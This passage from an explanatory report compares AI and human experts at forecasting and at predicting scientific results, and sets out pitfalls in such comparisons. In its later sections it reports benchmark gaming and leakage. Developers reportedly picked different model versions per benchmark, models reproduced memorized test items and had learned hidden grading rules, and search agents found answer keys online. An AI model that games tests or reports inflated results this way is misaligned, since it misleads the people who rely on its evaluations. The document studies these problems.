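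The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so they and the newest AI systems answered different questions. To adjust for difficulty on market questions, the institute subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, gives the results as of August.

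| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

Cassi's lead of 0.0047 is small compared with the width of either interval. The human figure is based on the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved.

Dominus also calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the market price. ForecastBench shows its forecasters a price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the superforecasters received one too. On the benchmark's index, higher is better and always answering 50% scores about 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better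 after a correction for running 527 tests.

A respectable score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill. But simple copying doesn't explain Cassi's result. Repeating the market price from the due date would have scored about 72.3, while Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Both beat the market in separate tests without the correction. Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had singled out those two before the analysis. Cassi's system and the superforecasters could still be making small improvements to a market price rather than forecasting independently.

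Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement a week later. Its *Not So Fast* objects mainly to the two-year-old human baseline. It also cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown, and describes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest rate decisions. The AI system in that test matched but did not beat the market, and according to its own explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

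The Forecasting Research Institute listed the age of the human forecasts as one of its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. It described the results as more consistent with AI matching the human forecasters than with AI beating them.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus has run live tests in which AI systems (bots) compete with professional forecasters chosen for their record on the platform. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports the results for spring 2026. Ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus combined each team's forecasts into one forecast per question. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. It also chose the bot team using separate questions, so a bot could not earn its place through lucky answers to the 99.

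For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

where each probability is the one that the team gave to the actual outcome. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8), or about −29. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

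| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

(The summer interval is calculated from the average and the p-value, assuming an ordinary t-test.)

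Until mid-2025, these results supported the skeptics of 2024. The professionals clearly won three of the first four seasons, and the bots did not improve steadily. The rise from −20.03 to −1.25 is about four times its standard error, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it. However, the questions changed between seasons, and a single news event can decide several questions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the remaining gap. This means that if the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would appear 93.5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. A small or noisy test will often fail to detect a real difference, so the "not statistically different" result from 31 questions in 2024 was weak evidence of equal skill.

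To show that two forecasters are about equally good, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points in either direction, the spring result would pass, because its interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. The summer result would fail even though its average is closer to zero, because the professionals could still be more than 6 points ahead. A margin can also be too wide. With the one Schoenegger and colleagues used, someone who always answered 50% could pass as the equal of a good crowd.

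An average can also hide a consistent difference. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, and the average scores did not differ significantly. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split at least as uneven as 64% would occur only about 1% of the time. Metaculus warned against treating the spring result as a tie.

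The near-parity is also limited to a team of the best bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

Other forecasters have changed their minds as the results have improved. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026, by then working with the AI forecasting company Preseen, de Neufville judged them close to human performance. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. The live tests make it plausible that the best systems equal top humans, but neither ForecastBench nor the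 Metaculus series shows that AI beats them overall.

One remaining challenge Alexander lists is conditional forecasting, such as predicting how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These forecasts are hard to score even in a live test, because only one election result occurs and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other.

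## Predicting the results of scientific studies

An experiment can answer conditional questions that an election can't, because researchers can set up both conditions and compare the results. A model that predicted those results well would help researchers decide which experiments to run. The scientific literature contains a huge number of finished experiments, so most tests of this skill are backtests.

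### BrainBench

The best-known claim comes from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). The task in its test, BrainBench, is to pick the original abstract from each of 200 pairs. The originals were published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. To make the altered versions, neuroscientists on the team changed the results with as few edits as possible, for instance by replacing "increases" with "decreases" or exchanging the roles of two brain regions. They left the background and methods alone and adjusted the rest so that the abstract still made sense.

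The expert baseline came from 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, with an average of 10 years' experience. Each judged six of the 200 pairs in the main set and three from an extra set that GPT-4 had altered, and rated their own expertise on each pair. The team dropped answers from people who recognized the study or replied within five seconds, which left 1,011 answers for the main set, about five per pair.

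The experts were right 63.4% of the time. This rose to 66.2% for the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise. Fifteen language models from 2022 and 2023 averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the experts. With 200 pairs, a score of 81.4% has a standard error of about 3 points, so luck doesn't explain the 18-point lead.

### Choosing the less surprising abstract

Luo and colleagues did not ask the models which abstract was real. They gave a model one version at a time and calculated its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a passage is to a language model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *t* tokens,

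perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens))

where Σ adds up the logarithms for all the tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means less surprise, and the version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

Suppose two 250-token versions differ in a single word. The model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "increases" in the original and 0.2 to "decreases" in the altered version, and the probabilities of all other tokens are the same. The altered version's perplexity is then (0.3 ÷ 0.2)^(1/250), or 1.0016, times the original's. If the original scores 10, the altered version scores 10.016, and the model gets the pair right. Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the size of the gap between the two perplexities, and the models were right more often when the gap was large.

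Both versions open with the same background and methods, which add the same amount of surprise to each. The model's choice depends on how probable it finds each version's results after that opening, and on how well the remaining text fits those results. To that extent, the method resembles prediction. The method requires access to a model's probabilities, so the study used openly available models.

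### What the controls exclude

Luo and colleagues first ran a partial-input control, scoring the sentences that contained a change without the rest of the abstract. The models did much worse. An awkwardly worded edit would still have been awkward in a lone sentence, and a general tendency for papers to report increases would still have favored "increases", so such cues can't account for the whole score.

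They then ran a swap test, replacing sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield, so that the text was still neuroscience but no longer described one study. Accuracy was higher than with no context but significantly lower than with the intact abstracts, so the models must have gained something from the text about the particular study.

Luo and colleagues also recorded which version a model selected at the first altered word, before it had processed any later text, and which it selected at the end of the abstract.

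| At the first altered word | At the end | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9% |

The model was right on 71% of the pairs at the first altered word and on 83% by the end. If an editor changes a result but forgets to change the conclusion, a model could use the contradiction to spot the fake. But the contradiction only appears later in the text, so it can't explain the 71%, which is already above the experts' score.

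Three further checks concern contamination. The first compares a model's perplexity with the output of zlib, an ordinary compression program that doesn't depend on any model's training data:

ratio = zlib entropy ÷ perplexity

A high ratio means that a passage is hard to compress but the model predicts it well, which suggests that the model has memorized it. Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which probably occurs many times in the training data, had a high ratio, and the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, the check is weak for scientific papers. Where Luo and colleagues knew what a model's training data contained, papers inside and outside the data had largely overlapping ratios, so the check can't show that the BrainBench abstracts were absent from the training data.

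The second check used publication dates. The training data of the three largest models ended in 2022, before the journal published any of the abstracts, but authors often post drafts online months before publication. Abstracts published in early 2023 were more likely to have had drafts online before the training data ended, so if the models had memorized drafts, the early pairs should have been easier for them. The correlations between publication date and difficulty were 0.003, −0.032 and 0.033, all indistinguishable from zero. With 200 pairs, the check could have missed a correlation of up to about 0.14.

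The third check is the strongest. Luo and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out drafts and every BrainBench item. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the experts. The largest, with 774 million, scored 72%. Its lead over the experts is about 2.4 times the standard error of that lead, if the model's errors and the experts' errors are unrelated. A model can therefore beat these experts without having seen the answers. Contamination could still have contributed to some of the higher scores, such as the 82.5% reached by Phi-3, a Microsoft model released in April 2024, after all the abstracts had appeared.

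People altered the abstracts in all 200 main pairs, and GPT-4 altered only the extra set of 100. The writer Erik Hoel thought GPT-4 had written the false abstracts, and raised a different objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Lit mag Guernica implodes, LLMs beat neuroscientists, CS vs. Philosophy deathmatch*. Hoel suggested that language models might simply be good at noticing a language model's edits, and wanted to see the result repeated with abstracts altered by people.

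The extra set is still useful for testing Hoel's explanation. If the models were recognizing machine edits, their lead should have been larger on the pairs GPT-4 altered. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* that it was smaller. The two sets could differ in other ways, but the comparison does not support Hoel's explanation.

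### Abstracts written after the results

A harder problem is that scientists already know the result when they write the background of an abstract. If a team finds that a drug improves memory, they may open with the need for better treatments, but if it makes memory worse, they may open with unexplained side effects. When an editor reverses the result and leaves the background alone, the two fit slightly less well. A model could pick the original abstract by checking which result better fits the background, but that background wouldn't exist before the experiment. This would be the same kind of leakage as in a judge's account of the facts.

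This is an argument rather than a finding, and the controls above don't test it. They show that the models use the context, but the framing is part of the context. Cutting the background removes both the framing and the description of the methods, and replacing sentences disrupts both. The model's success at the first altered word would also be expected if the framing had already pointed to the result. The GPT-2 versions trained from scratch could have learned from twenty years of papers how authors usually introduce each kind of finding.

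There is some evidence that the supposedly neutral parts of papers contain hints about the results. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post about a different test that used AI papers, mentions that introductions and methods sections often include later analysis and general discussion of the results.

As with the leaks in the tribunal cases, the framing can explain the models' lead only if the models used it more than the experts did. They may have, since the models and the experts seem to have relied on different information. How difficult one model found each pair correlated at 0.75 on average with how difficult another model found it, but at only 0.15 with how difficult the experts found it. The second correlation is low partly because five human answers are too few to measure a pair's difficulty well.

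Yáñez and colleagues combined the judgments of experts with those of three Llama 2 models on the pairs that GPT-4 had altered, giving more weight to confident answers. Adding a person always improved a team of models, even though the models were more accurate than the people. The experts must have gotten some pairs right that the models got wrong.

Researchers could test the framing argument directly by using a background that the scientists wrote before collecting any data, as in a preregistered study plan. They could also replace each opening with a bare description of the methods and see whether the models' accuracy falls more than the experts' does. Later work has instead reused the original design. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) applied it to 100 abstracts on wastewater treatment, using a language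 model to alter them. The instructions closely follow those that Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4, including the rule to leave the beginning of the abstract unchanged, so any hints in the framing remain.

### Training on reversed text

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience papers with the text reversed character by character, so that "neuron" became "noruen", and reversed the BrainBench abstracts in the same way. The smallest reversed model matched the experts and the largest beat them. The reversed models did slightly better than models trained on normal text, but the difference was not significant.

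Luo, Ramscar and Love see the models as general pattern learners that can extract predictive structure from almost any orderly input. They warn against taking the models' success as evidence that they process language as people do. Because no scientist could learn neuroscience from backward text, the result could also be read as showing that BrainBench requires no understanding of the subject, but the three researchers do not draw that conclusion. The reversed models also had higher perplexity than those trained on normal text, and the difficulty of the pairs for them correlated even more weakly with the difficulty for experts (0.05, against 0.13).

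The result is compatible with real knowledge of neuroscience because reversing a text destroys no information. If a paper links a brain region to a function, the reversed paper contains the same link in a different code. Probability theory also gives a reason to expect similar scores. The probability of a whole text is the same whichever end one starts from:

*P* × *P*(results | background) = *P*(results) × *P*

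A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would prefer the same abstract in both directions. This would also be true if it had learned how authors frame their findings, so the experiment can't separate knowledge of the brain from knowledge of how people write about it.

A model that processes BrainBench abstracts in reverse, from conclusion to background, does just as well as one that processes them in the usual order. This shows how far BrainBench is from forecasting. It measures how well the parts of a finished abstract fit together, whereas a scientist planning an experiment has only the first part.

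### Which of two AI ideas will work better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, considered BrainBench too easy and did not use altered texts. Their system received descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety rules, and predicted which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. They used a language model to extract the ideas and results from conference papers, and instructed it to leave the results out of the descriptions. Students then checked the test questions against the papers.

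Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and let the system search for papers from before June 2024, the model's training cutoff. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one later idea, and it was right on 77% of them.

The comparison with people used 45 pairs about language models and 25 researchers in the field, five for each of five topics. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what random guessing would give. The system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after seeing the scores, gave 27 (60%).

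The lead of seven questions is small, about 1.5 times its standard error if the two sides' errors are unrelated. Someone tossing a coin would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, so the system probably has some ability on these pairs. Wen and colleagues also scored the system strictly, presenting each pair in both orders and counting inconsistent answers as wrong.

Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper. A typical paper compares a new method with older ones, and authors tend to publish methods that win, so a model could often choose correctly by picking the idea that seemed newer. Wen and colleagues tested for this shortcut and for several other cues.

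| Possible cue | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The newer idea | Compare pairs that the newer idea won with pairs that the older one won | Accuracy was similar |
| The longer description | Compare pairs that the longer description won with pairs that the shorter one won | A slight bias toward longer descriptions |
| A famous laboratory | Add names such as OpenAI to the description of the losing idea | No notable drop in accuracy |
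| 289 differences suggested by a language model, such as more complex mathematics | Compare pairs where the feature pointed to the winner with pairs where it did not | On average 81.3% and 68.5%; for 34 features, the second figure was below 62% |

The system clearly wasn't just picking the newer idea. The last row is harder to interpret. The system did about 13 points better on average when such features pointed to the correct answer, but some of them may be good reasons to expect success. For example, Wen and colleagues argue that it is inherently harder to recognize a complex or specialized idea that fails.

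Wen and colleagues also tested each feature separately, so a system that combined many weak cues, as BERT did on the argument test, could pass every test in this table. They acknowledge that they can't rule out reliance on irrelevant features.

How the system was trained raises the same doubt. Before training on the pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% even with the search. Training it on the outcomes alone raised its score to 77%, while training it to write out its reasoning first left it at about 48%. The 6,000 pairs could have taught the model which ideas tend to work, or only how winning ideas look in conference papers. Wen and colleagues point out that the same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5, only from 45% to 53.7%, which makes a very simple shortcut unlikely, though a stronger model could still have found subtler ones.

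*Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, a later study, reported a similar result. Models with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% after training on pairs of this kind, while GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 61.1%. The smaller models' 16-point lead must come from something in the training pairs, whether useful research intuition or a quirk of the dataset.

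The best evidence for real skill comes from unpublished ideas. An earlier project collected 35 ideas, about half from an AI system and half from researchers, and paid experts to implement them, which took an average of 103 hours each. The experts carried out the ideas whether or not they worked, so the results weren't skewed by the tendency to publish successful ideas. The answers also couldn't have been in GPT-4.1's training data. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%).

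That is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The descriptions also came from write-ups the experts produced after the experiments, so the framing problem could arise here too. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so the score needs a simple baseline, such as always choosing the existing method.

### Predicting a result without being offered one

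BrainBench and the test of AI ideas both offer two answers, one of which is right, but scientists usually have to think of the possible results themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what scientists do. It has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, which specialists wrote from papers that appeared after March 2025. About 40% are multiple-choice, 32% ask for an answer in words and 28% ask for a number, which must fall within a range the specialists considered acceptable.

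Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 14% and 26% on SciPredict. Experts answering questions in their own specialties scored about 20%. These scores can't be compared directly with BrainBench's 81.4% because the two tests have very different chance levels. Guessing gives 50% on BrainBench. On SciPredict, it gives about 10% to 13% if each multiple-choice question has three or four options and one right answer, since guesses at the other questions will almost always be wrong. The weakest models were therefore barely above chance. The best models scored about 6 points higher than the experts, which is roughly twice the standard error of the difference, without correcting for their selection as the best of fifteen.

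The question writers also knew the results, so their descriptions could contain hints, but the low scores suggest that any hints gave away little. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search so that the models couldn't find the papers. The newest models came out months after March 2025 and could still have been trained on the results, but that would have raised their scores.

The experts' one clear advantage was knowing when they could predict an outcome. They got about 5% right when they thought nobody could predict the outcome without doing the experiment, and about 80% right when they thought it was highly predictable. The models got about 20% right regardless of how predictable they rated the question. On BrainBench, models were correct more often when the gap in perplexity was larger. The two results are compatible because SciPredict asked the models to rate themselves, and a model's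 probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its own ratings don't reflect.

Models have sometimes done far better on questions without answer options. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and 119 experts to forecast the sizes of effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between the forecasts and the measured effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts' combined forecast. GPT-4 matched the experts, but this was a single study, whereas SciPredict covers 33 subfields.

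All of these results come from models that newer ones have since replaced. SciPredict's low scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well the best models of December 2026 would do.

### Running the chosen experiments

To measure how well a model chooses experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (*TasteVal*, October 2026) ran the ones it chose. They didn't use published results, which removes the framing problem, since nobody can write hints about a result that doesn't exist yet.

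They created eight new tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model, and kept them secret to prevent contamination. The model under test described an experiment, a second AI system wrote and ran the code, and the first model used the results to choose the next one. The second system was the same in every run, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

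The 24 human experts used the same coding system under the same limits. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

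The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was significantly more efficient than the experts. The comparison favored the experts in one respect, because it used the best human attempt but the model's average over six attempts per task. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval included 1.

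A model could have raised its score by exploiting the scoring system. The models could see their scores on one set of data, but their final results came from another set that they couldn't see. An automated auditor also checked every run for rule-breaking and found none in the final submissions of the leading models. The auditor was itself built on Opus 5.5, and people reviewed only the cases it flagged, so it may have missed some violations. Still, these results are much better evidence of skill than a high score on old abstracts. It was premature in 2024 to say that AI had better judgment than experts about experiments, but by October 2026 it was true of the best model on these tasks.

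However, the tasks are narrow. They give quick, clear feedback and need only one chip, unlike much of the research at leading AI companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never tried this harder version, so their efficiency might have fallen too.

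The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also found many new combinations of known methods in 540 official submissions, but no entirely new component.

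Choosing good experiments isn't quite the same as predicting their results, so Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately. For each of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, they gave models a description and the earlier scores from the same run, then asked them to predict the next score. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run.

The researchers compared the models with two simple baselines. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. To find out how much error was unavoidable, they reran 24 experiments nine times each. Because results vary by chance, even someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would have had an error of at least 0.211. The best models closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and this limit, which puts their error at roughly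 0.41, clearly better than either baseline. No human experts took this part of the test.

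## Repeated attempts, selective reporting and questions seen in training

*TasteVal* compared the experts' best attempt with the model's average over six attempts. Selecting the model's best result instead can raise its score by several points, even when the questions contain no cues to the answer. Developers try many versions of a system, with different prompts, settings or training data, while experts usually take the test once. If developers score all the versions on the same test and report the best, part of the winning score is luck.

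### The best of twenty

Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model's true accuracy, its long-run average on questions of this kind, is 65%. The standard error of its score is

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) = 0.034

or about 3.4 points. If a team tests 20 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. That is 6.3 points, so the team would typically report about 71%. The model would seem to beat experts who scored 70%, although every version is five points worse than they are.

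The table gives the average gain, in points, for other numbers of versions and questions.

| Versions tried | 45 questions | 200 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 1.2 |

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items, so this kind of luck has little effect. Comparisons with experts are usually much smaller because experts' time is expensive. The radiology residents answered questions on 200 cases, and the AI researchers judged 45 pairs of ideas.

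Real versions of one system tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation is 0.75, the gain from picking the best of 20 versions on 200 questions is about 3 points, half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

Testing the winner on new questions removes the part of its gain that came from luck. The team picks the best version on the first 200 questions, then scores only that version on 200 new ones. If all the versions are equally accurate, the winner's average on the second set is 65% again. If they differ in quality, some of the gain remains. For example, if their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 will score about 7.3 points above the average version on the first set, and about 1.9 of those points will remain on the second.

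The new test set works only if the team doesn't use its results to choose again. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that the competition company Kaggle lets contestants follow their scores on one test set but uses a separate, secret set to decide the winner.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The site doesn't compare models with experts, but its ratings became a standard way to decide which model was best.

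Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several model variants privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the rating of the one they chose. The team counted 27 private variants tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 by Google. It found none from academic laboratories. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

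To measure the benefit of testing several variants, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated testing more variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

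LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It added that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. The point about noise is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its highest rating benefits from noise. The intervals extend about 21 points in each direction, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-rated of 27 identical copies would therefore get a rating about 21 points too high on average. Votes cast after the release would reduce this error, but the company would still benefit from having picked the variant that the site's users liked best.

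Companies that test more variants also collect more of the users' questions, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena ratings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Detecting this gain requires a different kind of test, because a model that has adapted to what Arena users ask and like would also do better on fresh Arena questions.

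Developers can also select a different version of a model for each test, so the combined results don't describe any single model that people can use. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

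### Staking everything on one outcome

A forecaster with a single entry can improve their chance of first place by gambling. Paleka and colleagues explain that many questions in a test may depend on one event, such as an election. A calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, allows for either candidate winning. A forecaster who treats one candidate's win as certain does worse on average but is more likely to come first.

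Suppose that parties A and B are equally likely to win an election, and three forecasters compete to predict whether each of ten policies will pass. Each policy has an 80% chance of passing if A wins and a 20% chance if B wins. Each forecaster gives all ten policies the same probability.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score if A wins | If B wins | Average | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
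| 50% (calibrated) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 80% (assumes A wins) | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 44% |
| 20% (assumes B wins) | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 44% |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average but comes first only if four, five or six policies pass. A developer who entered the other two forecasters and reported only the better one would beat a calibrated expert 88% of the time.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who used this strategy, deliberately choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. They don't know whether language models do the same, but the effect can occur without intent. If many models are overconfident in different directions, one of them will probably be overconfident in the right direction and come first.

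Correlated questions also make the usual standard error too small, because 200 questions that depend on one election contain much less information than 200 unrelated ones. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single event decides the result.

### Signs that a model has seen the test

A model may also do well because its training data contained the test questions. Researchers can check for this contamination by testing the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems.

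New questions can happen to be harder than old ones, so comparing scores on the two also requires a model that hasn't seen the old ones. In a controlled demonstration reported in *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a small model to memorize 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 new ones.

| Model | Public questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, before memorizing | 62.5% | 53% |
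| Small model, after memorizing | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5% | 81% |

After the small model memorized a set of questions, it beat GPT-4o-mini on that set but lost to it on new questions. The small model scored 26 points lower on the new questions, but it had already done about 10 points worse on them before memorizing anything, which leaves about 16 points attributable to memorization.

Another method compares a model's performance on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) cites an example from March 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automates the comparison by building questions from facts that changed before or after the cutoff. As with forecasting backtests, the reliability of the result depends on how accurate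 the stated cutoff date is.

Researchers can also search public training data for test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, in one large collection of training text. Models could therefore have seen the questions, but the overlap doesn't show how much this raised their scores. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that the same overlap affects some models more than others. The memorization check on the neuroscience abstracts was also limited because it could barely distinguish papers in the training data from papers outside it.

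### Models that recite the test

The most direct evidence that models saw test questions in training comes from models that write out test questions that were not in their prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, apart from differences in capitalization and spacing.

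Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. In one case it copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. The other three models averaged between 75.0 and 78.6. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. It cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 4%, which can't be a fair measure of its programming ability. The result is a good reason to distrust ERNIE's lead, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. The check may also have missed items that a model had memorized but didn't reproduce exactly.

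Finished models have similar problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker of whether AI agents have learned a benchmark's hidden grading rules. The text that Kimi K3.1 Pro produced while solving the tasks appeared to include such rules in 9 of 63 cases, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some of these may be good guesses. One hidden rule concerned the ranges of the four voices in a choir, which a model could have learned from music textbooks. Schaeffer and Räuker also found that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as guessing.

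In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test it had helped make standard, in which models fix real software bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems.

OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that a skilled programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. In a comparison with human programmers, the faulty tests would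 lower the experts' scores while contamination raised the model's score.

### Looking up the answers during the test

An agent that can search the web may find the answers even if its training data didn't include them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues) tested three research agents from Perplexity in 2025. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 points. Access to the site therefore added only about half a point to the total score, although the agents may also have found answers on other websites.

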